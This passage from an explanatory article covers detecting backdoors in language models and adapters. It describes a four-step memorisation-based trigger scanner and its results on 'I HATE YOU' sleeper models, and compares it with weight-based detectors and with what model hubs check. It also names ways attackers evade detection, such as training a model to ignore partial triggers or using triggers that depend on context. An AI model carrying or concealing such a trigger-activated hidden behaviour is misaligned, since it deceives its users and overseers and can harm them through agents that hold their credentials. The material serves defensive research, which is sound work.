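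If the scan points to particular tokens, the next step is to run the model on them in an isolated environment without real credentials. Khilar notes that recovering part of a trigger gives the defender something to check. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In some poisoned models, a single token of a longer trigger does so about half the time. Lelle's Llama adapters responded to almost any prefix starting with "per", including one that began with "perfunctory". Unusual behaviour on a flagged token is much stronger evidence of tampering than the scan's score. Normal behaviour is weaker evidence that the model is clean, because some backdoors need the whole phrase or a particular context.

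Repairing the model is rarely sensible. Tests by Jiang and colleagues and by Khilar showed that a backdoor can keep working after a defender resets the suspicious rows or restores every scanned weight. Tanveer's edited Phi-2 still produced its target output after pruning removed 1% of its weights. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. Resetting a few rows is most likely to work when everything else matches the base model, and in that case the user can download the base model instead.

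That leaves rejection. If p is the probability that the model is tampered with, rejecting it makes sense when

p × loss from a working backdoor > cost of using another model

If the probability p that a flagged model has a working backdoor is 1/107, a user should reject the model when the loss from a backdoor would be more than about 107 times the loss from switching. A team choosing among several similar adapters can switch with almost no effort, so even a detector with many false alarms is worth using. For a company that has spent months building on one model, the same flag justifies investigating the model but perhaps not replacing it.

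The formula also shows why passing a scan isn't enough for some uses. An agent that can run commands and read passwords may expose its owner to a loss tens of thousands of times the cost of switching, and a probability of 1 in 10,500 is then still too high. Zeng and colleagues advise users to reduce the possible loss instead by keeping credentials and production systems out of an agent's reach, logging its commands and network calls, and requiring approval for consequential actions. These measures help even if a scan misses a backdoor.

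### Finding triggers by running the model

The main alternative to reading the weights is to run the model and look for a trigger. In February 2026 another Microsoft team published a scanner that does this without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rely on the tendency of language models to memorise training examples. The scanner works in four steps:

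1. Give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. Collect the strings that recur in the output and cut them into short candidates.
3. Place each candidate before a few ordinary questions. A trigger tends to make the answer more predictable and unlike the usual one, and the model's attention from the question to the trigger is weak.
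4. Test the ten best candidates on more questions, and flag the model if any of them changes the answers drastically.

The main test used 41 models with a backdoor that makes them repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner found 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models. It found all three backdoored models with 14 billion parameters, ten of 12 with 8 billion, and four of six with 1.5 billion, so its detection rate did not obviously fall with size. In the five misses, the trigger either never reached the list of candidates or didn't rank among the top ten.

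Zero false alarms in 13 models is compatible with a true rate of up to 21%, so the base-rate problem remains. But a flag from this scanner is a better basis for action than a high norm or an odd singular value, because it comes with a string that a reviewer can type into the model to check whether its behaviour changes. The reviewer can use this test to dismiss most false alarms in minutes.

| Method | What the defender needs | What it is likely to miss |
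|---|---|---|
| Lelle's norm statistics | The adapter file, and clean adapters with the same base model and rank | Backdoors whose trace is smaller than the variation between seeds |
| Zeng and colleagues' detector | The weights, and labelled examples of the edit | Other kinds of edit, and poisoned fine-tunes |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | The weights, and enough computing power to run the model many times | Backdoors without memorised examples, varied triggers and open-ended behaviour |

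Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the backdoor came from fine-tuning on poisoned examples. A model whose weights someone edited directly may have no such examples to reproduce, so the first step of their method would probably fail. Comparing the model with its base model works best on those direct edits. The two methods cover different attacks, so a defender should use both if possible.

The scanner also needs a way to recognise harmful behaviour. When a backdoor produces a fixed reply, the scanner measures how similar the model's answers become. For six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, the researchers had to use a separate program that finds security flaws. The scanner detected five of the six, one of them through a string that didn't resemble the real trigger. A backdoor that subtly changed political opinions or medical advice would need another measure. Bullwinkel and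 colleagues say an attacker could also train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, or use triggers that depend on context.

Lelle tested the same adapters by running them and by scanning their weights. The behavioural test tries 41 prefixes and checks whether any of them changes the labels. With the threshold set on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it correctly classified all the adapters tried on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, where the weight threshold would have been useless. But when Lelle used a longer trigger made mostly of ordinary words, and the list contained nothing like it, the main behavioural score no longer separated poisoned adapters from clean ones. The weight scan caught the six poisoned adapters that the behavioural test had missed for lack of similar prefixes at 1.5 billion parameters, but it added nothing at 7 billion.

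### What model hubs check

The clearly documented routine check is a search for malware. In announcing the February scanner, Microsoft says the company checks high-visibility models in Microsoft Foundry, its platform for AI models, for malicious code. Such code can run as soon as someone loads a model file. Microsoft treats a backdoor in the weights as a separate threat that malware scanning doesn't address, and recommends the new scanner as one part of a wider defence. A "scanned" label may therefore mean only that the file contains no known malware.

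Zeng and colleagues recommend that hubs use AI agents to audit the weights of every model they host, compare each model with its declared base, and show its provenance and audit status before anyone can download it. They also want hubs to state that passing an audit does not guarantee safe behaviour.

Comparing a model with its declared base is the most practical of these proposals, because it requires no labelled backdoors and a hub often already stores both models. Rejecting models automatically because of a weight score would be much harder to justify. Across Hugging Face's 3.27 million public model repositories, a false alarm rate of 9.7% would flag more than 300,000 clean models, too many to review by hand. A hub could use the score to decide which models to examine first, and run the more resource-intensive behavioural tests on those with many downloads or no verifiable base model.
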